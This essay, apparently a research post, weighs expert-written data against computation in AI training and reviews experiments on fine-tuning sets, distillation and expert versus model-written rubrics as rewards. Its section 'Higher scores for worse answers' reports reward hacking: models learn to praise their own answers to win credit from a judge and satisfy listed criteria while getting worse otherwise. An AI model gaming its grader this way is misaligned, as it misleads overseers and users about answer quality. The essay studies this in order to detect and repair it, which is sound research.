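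To measure σ for expert data, a laboratory would have to vary the number of expert-written tasks and the amount of computation separately. It might train copies of one model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tasks, with three amounts of computation for each, and test all nine on new tasks. If 1,000 tasks with ten times the computation gave the same score as 10,000 tasks, computation would be a good substitute for expert input. The two would be complements, at least in that range, if extra computation could never raise the 1,000-task model to that score. σ could also differ between fields, or fall as a model exhausts its tasks.

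Budgets allow a rougher test. Suppose a laboratory spends 20 times as much on computation as on experts, and computation then becomes ten times cheaper relative to experts. The spending ratio would fall to about 6 if σ is 0.5, stay at 20 if σ is 1, and rise to 200 if σ is 2.

willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, expects roughly the pattern that complements would produce. His July 2026 essay puts laboratories' spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year and predicts more than $100 billion by 2030, because free text is running out and data matters as much as computation. If spending does grow that fast, it will support his view without proving it. Laboratories might also buy more data because they had switched to training methods that need it, which would change the budget even if σ stayed the same.

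### What it would cost to cover the economy by hand

Suppose that computation can't replace expert tasks at all, and that laboratories have to buy some for every kind of work. O*NET, a catalogue from the US Department of Labor, divides the American workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 activities that make up their jobs, figures that appear in Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*. If each activity needs 1,000 training tasks and each of those costs $1,000, the total is

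18,797 × 1,000 × $1,000 ≈ $18.8 billion

That is about what OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026, or less than three years of spending on data suppliers by willdepue's figure. The estimate is crude, and the table shows how the result varies when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed.

| Changed assumption | Total cost |
|---|---|
| A training task costs $200 | $3.8 billion |
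| A training task costs $20,000 | $376 billion |
| Each activity needs 100 training tasks | $1.9 billion |
| Each activity needs 10,000 training tasks | $188 billion |
| Transfer is strong, and training on one activity in 20 is enough | $0.9 billion |
| Transfer is weak, and each activity needs separate tasks for 20 settings | $376 billion |

Transfer matters most because it is the least certain of these assumptions and could raise or lower the total by a large factor. Prices at least have a known range. O*NET lists preparing wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts as a single activity of lawyers. If a model that learns to draft leases also gets better at wills and insurance claims, a laboratory can skip most of the list. But if it has to learn each document separately, in each country and each firm's software, the count of 18,797 is far too low.

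Greenblatt expects a lot of transfer. He guessed in the debate that randomly chosen training environments for Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, look very different from the ways people use it. But a few months earlier he had written that models' judgement doesn't carry over well between fields, and that it improves more slowly where RL is difficult.

Labour might be a tighter limit than money. If experts receive two-thirds of the price and earn $45 an hour, a $1,000 task pays for about 15 hours of work. The whole programme would then take about 280 million hours, or a year's full-time work for 140,000 people. Mercor's workforce, at its size and hours in early 2026, would need roughly 15 years. Reviewing and managing the work would add more hours. If half the tasks became too easy each year, replacing them would cost $9.4 billion annually.

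Some work doesn't fit into the calculation. O*NET's list for lawyers, for example, includes presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants, which a simulated office can imitate only poorly. The last few activities in a job may also be worth far more than an equal number of earlier ones. As willdepue points out, a dataset that improves a model by 1% can justify a very high price if it lets the model do all of a job instead of 99% of it.

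Laboratories would also have trouble checking their progress. Mercor selected 29 public tests of practical work and found that they had five or more questions on only 924 of the 18,797 activities. It estimated that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on activities with little or no coverage. Mercor sells tests and training data, so it benefits if customers see large gaps. It also acknowledged that missing relevant tests would make coverage look lower. Still, without tests for most kinds of work, a laboratory can't tell which activities it could safely leave out.

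### Forethought's argument

It would be cheaper to invent a learning method that needs far fewer examples. In the model with a σ of 0.5, a method that gets ten times as much from each expert task has the same effect as ten times as much human input. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, a September 2026 essay by the research organisation Forethought, relies heavily on this possibility. The essay is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and make it go faster and faster without needing more chips.

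The essay considers three periods. In the first, before AI systems match human researchers, it accepts that data could cause significant delays. There is plenty of code to train on, but little material that shows good judgement about which experiments to run. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly, laboratories may have to build environments for most parts of AI research.

Forethought expects the amount of data to matter less once AI systems do the research, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and because researchers can reuse data across many experiments. It does expect two other problems. Laboratories now improve their data using human experts and human-built software, and this source runs out when models surpass the experts. Models also understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of pages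 about them, and a newly invented method would have no such literature. Forethought thinks AI systems could overcome both problems by spending longer on each example and generating their own explanations, though this would be somewhat slower.

In the last period, a much more efficient learning method would let AI systems learn ordinary jobs. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, providing 300 years of experience within four months. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, and that data problems would at most double the length of the explosion.

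The claim that data problems would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating holds only if the problems don't worsen too quickly from one advance to the next. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the first is not delayed, the second takes twice as long as it otherwise would and the third four times as long, all three take 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Forethought argues that the proportional delay would be roughly the same at every stage, because each new method starts with no literature about it. That is plausible, but it is an assumption.

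It is also unclear how much past software progress came from better data. Forethought acknowledges that better data may explain a large fraction of the measured gains. If experts produced that data, then a forecast that extends the trend implicitly assumes a continuing supply of experts. Greenblatt believes that improvements in pretraining data came mostly from learning how to select and filter text, which needs little expert labour. Patel told Greenblatt that he and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment that combines training methods and datasets from different years to separate their effects. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for tests that isolate the contribution of data.

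In its reasoning about new jobs, Forethought usefully distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train a network to master either game, and the network design behind language models also works for images and sound. These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it needs little data there. AlphaZero played an enormous number of games against itself, and CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Forethought points to people as proof that much more efficient learning is possible, but their example doesn't show how soon AI systems would find such a method.

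Recording people at work would also miss a good deal. The proposal needs 923,000 people, or 1,000 for each of O*NET's 923 occupations, which is a large number but not an impossible one. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that the harder problem is that some of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, such as how to run a company successfully for the coming decades. Reed also expected a first round of recordings to fail and later ones to take months each, which would stretch the process over several years.

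Forethought's concession about the period before AI systems match human researchers is the part of its argument most relevant to what laboratories buy now. During that period, laboratories can't count on a learning method that nobody has invented, so the number of environments they need depends mainly on how much the skills learned in one transfer to others.

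## Experiments that vary training data while holding compute fixed

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that better training data accounts for a large fraction of what forecasters usually call algorithmic progress, meaning the AI progress they don't credit to growing computation. One of his examples was Qwen3, a Chinese model that is much stronger than Meta's Llama 2 despite having almost the same network design and training method. He credited the improvement to Qwen3's training data, which included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the abilities that developers measure.

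Millidge also compared expert data with expert systems, an older kind of program that encoded specialists' knowledge directly as rules. He wrote that laboratories now pay specialists for worked examples and train a model to imitate them. This made him expect human-level AI slightly later, because covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

The first claim could be true without the second. For example, nobody paid an expert to write most of Qwen3's synthetic questions. Millidge relied on his experience in the field, but he proposed testing the first claim by training old and new model designs on both old and new data, always with the same amount of computation. To confirm the comparison with expert systems, researchers would also have to remove the expert-written material and measure how much of the gain disappeared.

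### What "algorithmic progress" measures

A February 2026 guide from Epoch AI defines progress in AI software as a fall in the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If a model once took 1,000 units of computation and developers can now match it with 100, software has become ten times as efficient. A better network design and a cleaner set of web pages to train on both count as software progress, so the measure doesn't separate their effects.

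The guide's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold every year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large, and the guide suggests that better data accounts for much of it.

Some design changes also become more valuable as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed the components of small language models one at a time and measured the effect on efficiency. They attributed 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that matter more with more computation. One was the switch from an older type of network to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better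 balance between model size and the amount of text. They also cited an estimate that data selection improved efficiency by at most threefold, but considered it too uncertain to include in their total.

That low figure is only weak evidence against Millidge's view, because Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text. Training on exam-style questions could greatly raise a model's exam scores without improving its predictions of ordinary web pages.

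### Seven years of text and seven years of methods

Patel and Han have since run an experiment close to the one Millidge proposed. Patel had described it on the Dwarkesh Podcast before the results were known. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text collection and one public recipe (a network design and its training settings). The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Its developers made the newest, UltraFineWeb, by filtering a far larger scrape of the web with a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

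Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations with the same amount of computation, about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and did further runs using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They measured a gain by dividing the computation the old version needed to reach a given score by the computation the new version needed.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
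|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Recipe only | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Both | About 15 times | 1.57 times |

Patel and Han summarised this as 3.24 times more gain from data than from model improvements, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because such gains multiply, it's fairer to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. That share is still rough, because the separate gains multiply to about 44 but changing both together gave only about 15. Either some of the benefit overlaps or the measurements are noisy.

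The largest runs were also tiny compared with GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, or 30,000 times as many. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text even when it is mixed with bad. Heavy filtering can also leave so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times. Many changes to recipes were meant to stop very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small runs don't measure. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar dependence on scale even among small models, where the Transformer's advantage over the older network grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they required better predictions.

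The choice of tests mattered too. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their tests use ordinary English prose. A test of medicine or law might have favoured the Pile.

Small experiments can still be useful for choosing between collections. Another group trained models on 25 collections and compared them in pairs. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that produced the better model with 150 million weights also produced the better one with a billion. I therefore trust the finding that data mattered a great deal, but I trust the exact multiplier less.

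Experiments that hold compute fixed also don't measure how much growing compute contributed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that, among the most capable models, scaling alone would have raised a benchmark score by more than it actually rose, and that other factors partly offset the gain. Data could therefore account for two-thirds of the gain at fixed compute but a much smaller part of the progress that users see.

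### Filtering text and writing it

Patel and Han mostly tested selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and did not test data written by paid experts. The twelvefold gain therefore came mainly from gathering and filtering text that people had already written for other reasons. The result supports Millidge's claim about data but not his comparison with expert systems.

A developer can improve a filter by training small models on different selections of text, testing them and keeping the rule that worked best. More computation allows more trials, and the chosen rule can then sort billions of pages. Greenblatt therefore counts better filtering as an algorithmic improvement. That seems right when asking whether progress depends on hand-engineering, although people still write the tests that determine which text counts as good.

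*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, distinguishes data filtering from both paid expert writing and model-generated text. Its example is nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware, and 8 from better data. Its author admits to having no experience training language models and chose the factors to fit the total, but the guess for data is close to Patel and Han's result.

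Filtering can only select from data that already exists. By removing worse material, it raises average quality towards what Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. To exceed that ceiling, someone or something has to create new data, and Forethought points out that expert-built RL environments already make this possible.

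### A thousand examples

Paid writing matters more after pretraining, when datasets are small enough to trace who wrote them. *LIMA* (2023) describes an early set of 1,000 prompts and replies, some from question-and-answer forums and others written by hand for the project. Its developers proposed that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and that later training teaches them which style to use with people.

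Fine-tuning examples can affect more than a model's style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school mathematics, did that task much better than a model trained on LIMA's examples. But when GPT-4o compared the mathematics answers, it more often chose those from the LIMA-trained model, even though many were wrong.

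In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a similar number of examples but chose much harder problems. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly from mathematics websites, contests and exams, and had Google's Gemini write the reasoning and answers. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled 1,000 across subjects, favoring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

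A random 1,000 examples from the same pool gave 36.7%, and 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the original model. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3% but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. The contest has only 30 questions, so the whole pool's advantage over the selected 1,000 was one correct answer. Statistically, the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

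Muennighoff and colleagues graded the 1,000 generated answers and found only 53.6% correct. The model evidently learned a way of working through problems more than it learned the solutions, and it didn't need a person to demonstrate that way of working. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how the team later built a better model, s1.1, by keeping its small-data approach but replacing Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's.

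Ye, Huang and colleagues (*LIMO*, 2025) trained a Qwen model on 817 mathematics problems selected from tens of millions. Both people and models had written candidate solutions. The researchers read these to identify what the best had in common, such as frequent checking and fuller explanations of difficult steps, then used rules and a language model to choose which solutions to include. After this training, the model scored 57.1% on AIME. The same model scored 50.2% when trained instead on 114,000 examples with reasoning from R1, and 6.5% when trained on 100,000 contest problems with less carefully selected solutions.

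These scores are hard to compare with those from s1. On the same contest, the Qwen model before fine-tuning scored 16.5% in tests by Ye and colleagues and 26.7% in tests by Muennighoff and colleagues. One group averaged scores over 16 attempts per question and the other used a single attempt, which may explain some of the gap.

Ye and colleagues also sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality, regardless of who or what had written them. Training on the best level instead of the worst added about 15 points on AIME. So careful explanation helps, but the experiment gives no reason to think that a person has to write it. In another experiment, R1 wrote all the solutions and only the difficulty of the questions changed. The hardest set improved the AIME score by 16 points, although its questions came from earlier AIME contests and so resembled the test questions.

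Pretraining made a much larger difference. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size and design on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. The newer model had seen better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. They concluded that small training sets bring out abilities a model already has, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from s1. If so, a few hundred examples may be enough for contest mathematics, which people discuss at length online, but not for work that a model has barely encountered.

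### Testing each step of a dataset

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. They changed one step at a time, produced 31,600 examples for each version and fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on them. This keeps the number of examples fixed, but compute still varies somewhat because some examples are longer than others.

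They first compared 62 sources of questions in mathematics, code and science, using R1 to answer all of them. The choice of source mattered, with the best set of code questions beating the worst by 17.2 points on average across all the tests. But human authorship made no consistent difference. In mathematics, the best model-written questions led to a score of 58.8% and the best human-written ones 58.5%. In science, questions that a model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks led to a score of 45.3%, slightly above the 43.2% for physics questions from a forum.

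Selecting questions by difficulty, or by the length of a model's answer, raised scores in mathematics and code by about 4 to 6 points over random selection. Filtering the answers didn't help enough to justify the smaller dataset. Collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, so a developer can get much more training data from the same human-written problems. QwQ-32B was the best teacher (the model that supplies the answers), even though it scored lower than R1 on several of the tests.

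Guha and colleagues then built a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The model trained on it beat DeepSeek's distilled model of similar size by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests. The same small model also did better when trained on their data than on the LIMO or s1.1 sets, so fine-tuning could still produce larger gains than those small sets had.

| Dataset | Examples | Who or what wrote the questions | Who or what wrote the answers |
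|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | Forum users and people working on the project | Forum users and people working on the project |
| s1 | 1,000 | Mostly writers of contests and exams | Gemini |
| LIMO | 817 | Mostly writers of contests and school problems | People and several models |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | A model for the mathematics; people and models for the rest | QwQ-32B |

All three reasoning projects focused on subjects with short, checkable answers and plenty of public material. Guha and colleagues also left out RL, so their results don't show whether model-written tasks would work as well in RL.

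### Human work inherited from a teacher

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, makes it harder to count the computation needed to produce a model. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of BERT's training computation. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, so producing it took 103% of that computation in total. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models from its estimates of progress because the computation for their final training run doesn't include the computation used for the models they learned from.

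Estimates of human labour need the same correction. Nobody had to write the reasoning in s1, but people wrote the text on which Google trained Gemini, and Google may also have paid experts for demonstrations and ratings. R1's developers collected thousands of example conversations before other groups began training models on its answers. A student model gets some of the benefit of this work even though none of it appears in its own dataset.

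Suppose experts spend 100,000 hours on data for a teacher model, and another laboratory then spends 100 hours choosing questions for a student model that copies it. The 100 hours show how little work the second laboratory needs to catch up, but they leave out the earlier expert work that the student's abilities also required. If 50 laboratories copy the same teacher, each student's equal share of that earlier work is 2,000 hours, but the teacher still had to exist before any of them could copy it.

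Distillation can therefore get much more use out of the same expert work, as copying an environment does, but it doesn't show that the most advanced laboratories could do without that work. They have no stronger model to copy. They can use their own earlier models as teachers, or have a model spend longer on each answer and train on the result, but those models may have learned from experts too. To find out how much the teacher's expert data matters, a laboratory would have to train two teachers with the same amount of compute, one with expert data and one without, and compare the models trained on their outputs.

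Greenblatt proposed to Patel a different comparison, in which Mythos would build two post-training processes, one using current methods and very few human experts, the other using 2024 methods and a great many experts. Both would have access to internet data. He expected the process with few experts to do quite well. Since his proposal changes both the methods and the number of experts, a fuller experiment would also try current methods with many experts and 2024 methods with few. Even then, Mythos would bring what it had learned from earlier expert data to every version, so the experiment would measure the value of hiring more experts now, not the value of the expert work that helped produce Mythos.

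## Experiments that use expert-written rubrics as the reward

In contest mathematics, it made little difference whether people or models wrote the training questions. Experts may matter more in medical advice, which has no answer key, so the reward depends on criteria that someone has to write. Researchers can test this by training the same model twice on the same questions, once with experts' rubrics and once with a language model's.

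### From criteria to a reward

In a weighted rubric, criteria for things a good answer should avoid have negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning the verdicts of the grading model, or judge, into a reward:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria that apply ÷ sum of the positive weights

A negative result counts as 0. The division makes 1 the highest possible reward, however long the rubric is.

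The rubric for the feverish baby gave 10 points for urging an examination, 5 for explaining the risk of serious infection and 3 for listing warning signs. Suppose the doctor adds an 8-point penalty for recommending ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for a two-month-old. Four attempts might then score as follows.

| Answer | Calculation | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all three positive criteria | 18 ÷ 18 | 1.00 | +1.52 |
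| Urges an examination and explains the risk, but recommends ibuprofen | (10 + 5 − 8) ÷ 18 | 0.39 | −0.19 |
| Explains the risk and lists warning signs, but doesn't urge an examination | (5 + 3) ÷ 18 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Only recommends ibuprofen | −8 ÷ 18, counted as 0 | 0.00 | −1.29 |

The third answer leaves out the most important advice, but training barely discourages it because the points it earns on two less important criteria make up for the points it loses. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group.

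### HealthBench

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, is the clearest public record of expert rubric writing. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), and produced about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. The conversations cover seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions.

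OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and checked its verdicts against physicians' on 60,896 examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the seven themes, and it ranked above the bottom third of physicians in all seven. So GPT-4.1 can apply a physician's criteria about as reliably as another physician can.

Physicians also wrote answers for HealthBench, and these score surprisingly badly on its rubrics. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared them with deliberately poor answers, which a small model had written to satisfy a rubric for a different question. The physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time, perhaps because doctors answer more briefly than the rubrics require. A high HealthBench score therefore doesn't mean that a model gives better advice than a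 doctor.

By August 2025, the best models' average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year. Their worst-case scores were still about a third lower than their averages, a gap that matters in an emergency.

### *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested medical and science rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study for Scale AI, which sells expert data. They collected about 20,000 questions in each field and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with 16 attempts per question.

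The judge either scored each criterion separately or read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, it improved the trained model's score, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPQA-Diamond isn't graded with rubrics, so the model can't have gained there merely by learning what a rubric judge rewards.

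Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise". They did only slightly better than a judge that compared each attempt with the reference answer without a rubric. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge some information about what a good answer looks like.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians' rubrics were available, and tested it on 1,000 others.

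| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rewarding a model for meeting physicians' criteria helped far more than training it to imitate experts' answers. This fits the poor scores of physicians' own answers, but the comparison also favours rubrics because the test itself uses them.

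The reference answer raised the result for model-written rubrics by 3.9 points, and Gunjal and colleagues concluded that expert guidance is crucial. But the model-written rubrics' lead of 1.1 points over the physicians' rubrics means little, because the result of a similar training run elsewhere in the study differed by more than that. That run used the same model, a similar training set, and rubrics from the same writer, again with reference answers, but scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%.

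### Human-written, model-written and combined rubrics

The most direct comparison also comes from Scale AI. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 1,500 general questions and 1,864 expert questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. People wrote a rubric for every question, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own rubrics for the same questions.

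A third version combined the two. During training, o3-mini compared the current model's answers with those of an earlier version and wrote new criteria for any differences the human rubric didn't cover, adding about eight per question. For example, a rubric about testing for carbon dioxide gave nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, so an answer padded with irrelevant chemistry also got full marks. o3-mini could detect the padding and write a criterion against it.

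| Training questions | Before training | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics | Human rubrics plus model's additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Science and mathematics | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 | 41.5 |

In both sets, model-written rubrics produced about 60% of the improvement that human-written ones did. Using human-written rubrics instead raised scores by about two points, and the model's additions raised them by about two more. These differences are small for tests of 487 and 332 questions, but almost the same in both.

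The scores come from human-written rubrics, however, so they favour a model trained on rubrics in the same style. On tests without such rubrics, the model trained on human rubrics had a less consistent advantage. In AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to everyday requests, it won 46.4% of comparisons, and the model trained on o3-mini's rubrics won 39.5%. After correcting for answer length, the figures were 28.0% and 28.2%, so training on human rubrics may have made the model's answers longer as well as better. On GPQA-Diamond, the model trained on human rubrics scored 36.2% and the model trained on o3-mini's scored 36.6%.

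The comparison also doesn't include a version in which o3-mini kept adding criteria to its own rubrics. Without one, it's unclear whether such additions could have replaced the human criteria or worked only because the human criteria were already good.

To reuse physicians' work, Yang and colleagues grouped similar HealthBench criteria for health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes, and reduced them to 29 general principles. One principle is that an answer shouldn't invent clinical information the user hasn't reported. For each new question, a model selects the relevant principles. Two experts checked how 500 of the criteria had been grouped, and the whole process took several weeks.

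Training a small Qwen model with these principles gave a HealthBench score of 34.5%, compared with 32.1% for rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question. The principles came close to the full physician-written rubrics and did better than GPT-4.1's rubrics on a medical test from China. Physicians spent months writing the original criteria, but other laboratories can reuse the 29 principles without repeating that work.

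In these experiments, human-written criteria usually had an advantage of two or three points on a 100-point scale, but model-written rubrics still produced much of the gain.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

Gunjal and colleagues had six models write HealthBench rubrics without reference answers. Training on rubrics from the smallest, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, gave a score of 31.9%. Rubrics from GPT-4o gave the highest score of the six, 34.2%, which was 0.6 points below the score from physicians' rubrics. Stronger models seemed to write better rubrics, but those from a Qwen model more than four times the size of the smallest gave a slightly lower score, 31.1%. The differences are small and have no error bars, so we can't tell whether using stronger models really narrowed the gap with physicians' rubrics.

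Better procedures have since improved model-written rubrics. *RubricHub* (2026) reports that replacing the model-written rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with its own, also written by models, raised a HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. This gain is several times the usual difference in scores between training on human-written and model-written rubrics.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write five drafts of each rubric and kept the one that best separated a strong model's answers from a weak model's. GPT-5.1 then wrote poor answers that might still pass, added criteria to catch their faults, and dropped criteria that evasive answers could meet. The researchers compared how these rubrics and experts' rubrics ranked answers, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Average agreement rose from 0.36 for a single draft to 0.43 after two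 rounds of revision. On HealthBench, a model trained with these rubrics scored 3.2 points higher than one trained with the best competing automatic method.

More computation produced better rubrics, but 0.43 is still far from full agreement. Tkachenko and colleagues also supplied GPT-5.1 with sample answers from physicians, so their method still relied on some expert work. Neither project trained a model on human rubrics for comparison, so we don't know whether the improved rubrics work as well as human ones for training.

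Tests of grading suggest that the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics remains wide on some questions. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers and asked models to pick the answer people preferred in each pair, using either the models' own rubrics or human-written ones.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric | Human advantage |
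|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

The human advantage was no smaller with GPT-5.1 than with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Sampling more model-written rubrics didn't help either. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, just two human criteria per question gave 75.4% accuracy, compared with 58.0% using Gemini's own rubrics.

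These gaps are much larger than those in training, partly because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs of answers, in which the worse answer often looked more polished. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% beat one that asked for the rate.

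Skalnes and colleagues tested newer models as rubric writers in October 2026. They had GPT-5.6 Terra make the smallest edits needed for its answers to 105 HealthBench questions to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, then checked the edited answers against the physicians' rubrics. With rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5, the edited answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had missed. Rubrics from two weaker models produced no significant gain.

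When GPT-5.6 Terra instead edited its answers to fail the model-written rubrics, the answers stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. The model-written rubrics were therefore good at detecting a bad answer but poor at showing how to improve a good one. This problem may grow as models' answers improve, because models will increasingly need criteria that identify what is still missing. But training on thousands of rubrics might improve a model in ways that no single minimal edit would show.

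Human-written rubrics sometimes do worse than automatically generated ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a contest between rubrics for research questions. An automatic method won 70% of its comparisons, rubrics that a model wrote from memory won 40%, and human-written rubrics won 28%. A model can search a large literature for points that one annotator would miss, whereas the question about savings required someone to notice that the user had left something out.

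### Higher scores for worse answers

Training can also raise a rubric score without improving the answers. Rezaei and colleagues mention models that learned to praise their own answers, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and a judge grading for relevance often gave them credit for it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) tested for this by regrading answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text. An answer lost credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

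At one stage of training in that study, the original judge gave full marks to all eight answers for 41.2% of questions. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same score, so a rubric can become useless before the model has mastered the task.

A stricter judge solves only part of the problem, because the rubric itself can leave things out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes these omissions from errors by the judge. In its experiments, a trained model beat the original when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges compared the answers without one. The trained model had met the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric didn't mention, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Both comparisons used judges of the same class, so a weak judge can't easily explain the reversal.

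*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but scores only a random selection of its criteria at each step. This makes it harder for a model to rely on a few easy ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in model-written rubrics before training, and reports gains that didn't come from longer or more heavily formatted answers. o3-mini's additions are based on what the model does during training, and some penalised excessive detail or long lists.

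Most of these repairs use models rather than experts, but showing that they worked still requires an independent standard. Rezaei and colleagues used human-written rubrics for this.

### What the expert contributes

Physicians can contribute medical knowledge, taste in deciding what a particular patient needs, and checks for errors. Yang and colleagues helped separate knowledge from taste by adding the relevant principles from their set of 29 to GPT-5's instructions, without training the model. Its context-awareness score rose from 23% to 50%, while its accuracy score rose only from 64% to 69%. Most of the principles contain no specific medical facts. GPT-5 could already ask for missing information but often didn't until instructed to.

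One of their training examples shows the same thing. A user asked a smaller model to turn brief notes about a child's ear infection into a standard clinical note. Before training, the model added examination findings that the user hadn't reported, including a bulging eardrum, and scored −0.25 (HealthBench allows negative scores). After training on the principles, it kept to the reported facts and scored 0.82, an improvement that didn't require learning anything new about ear infections.

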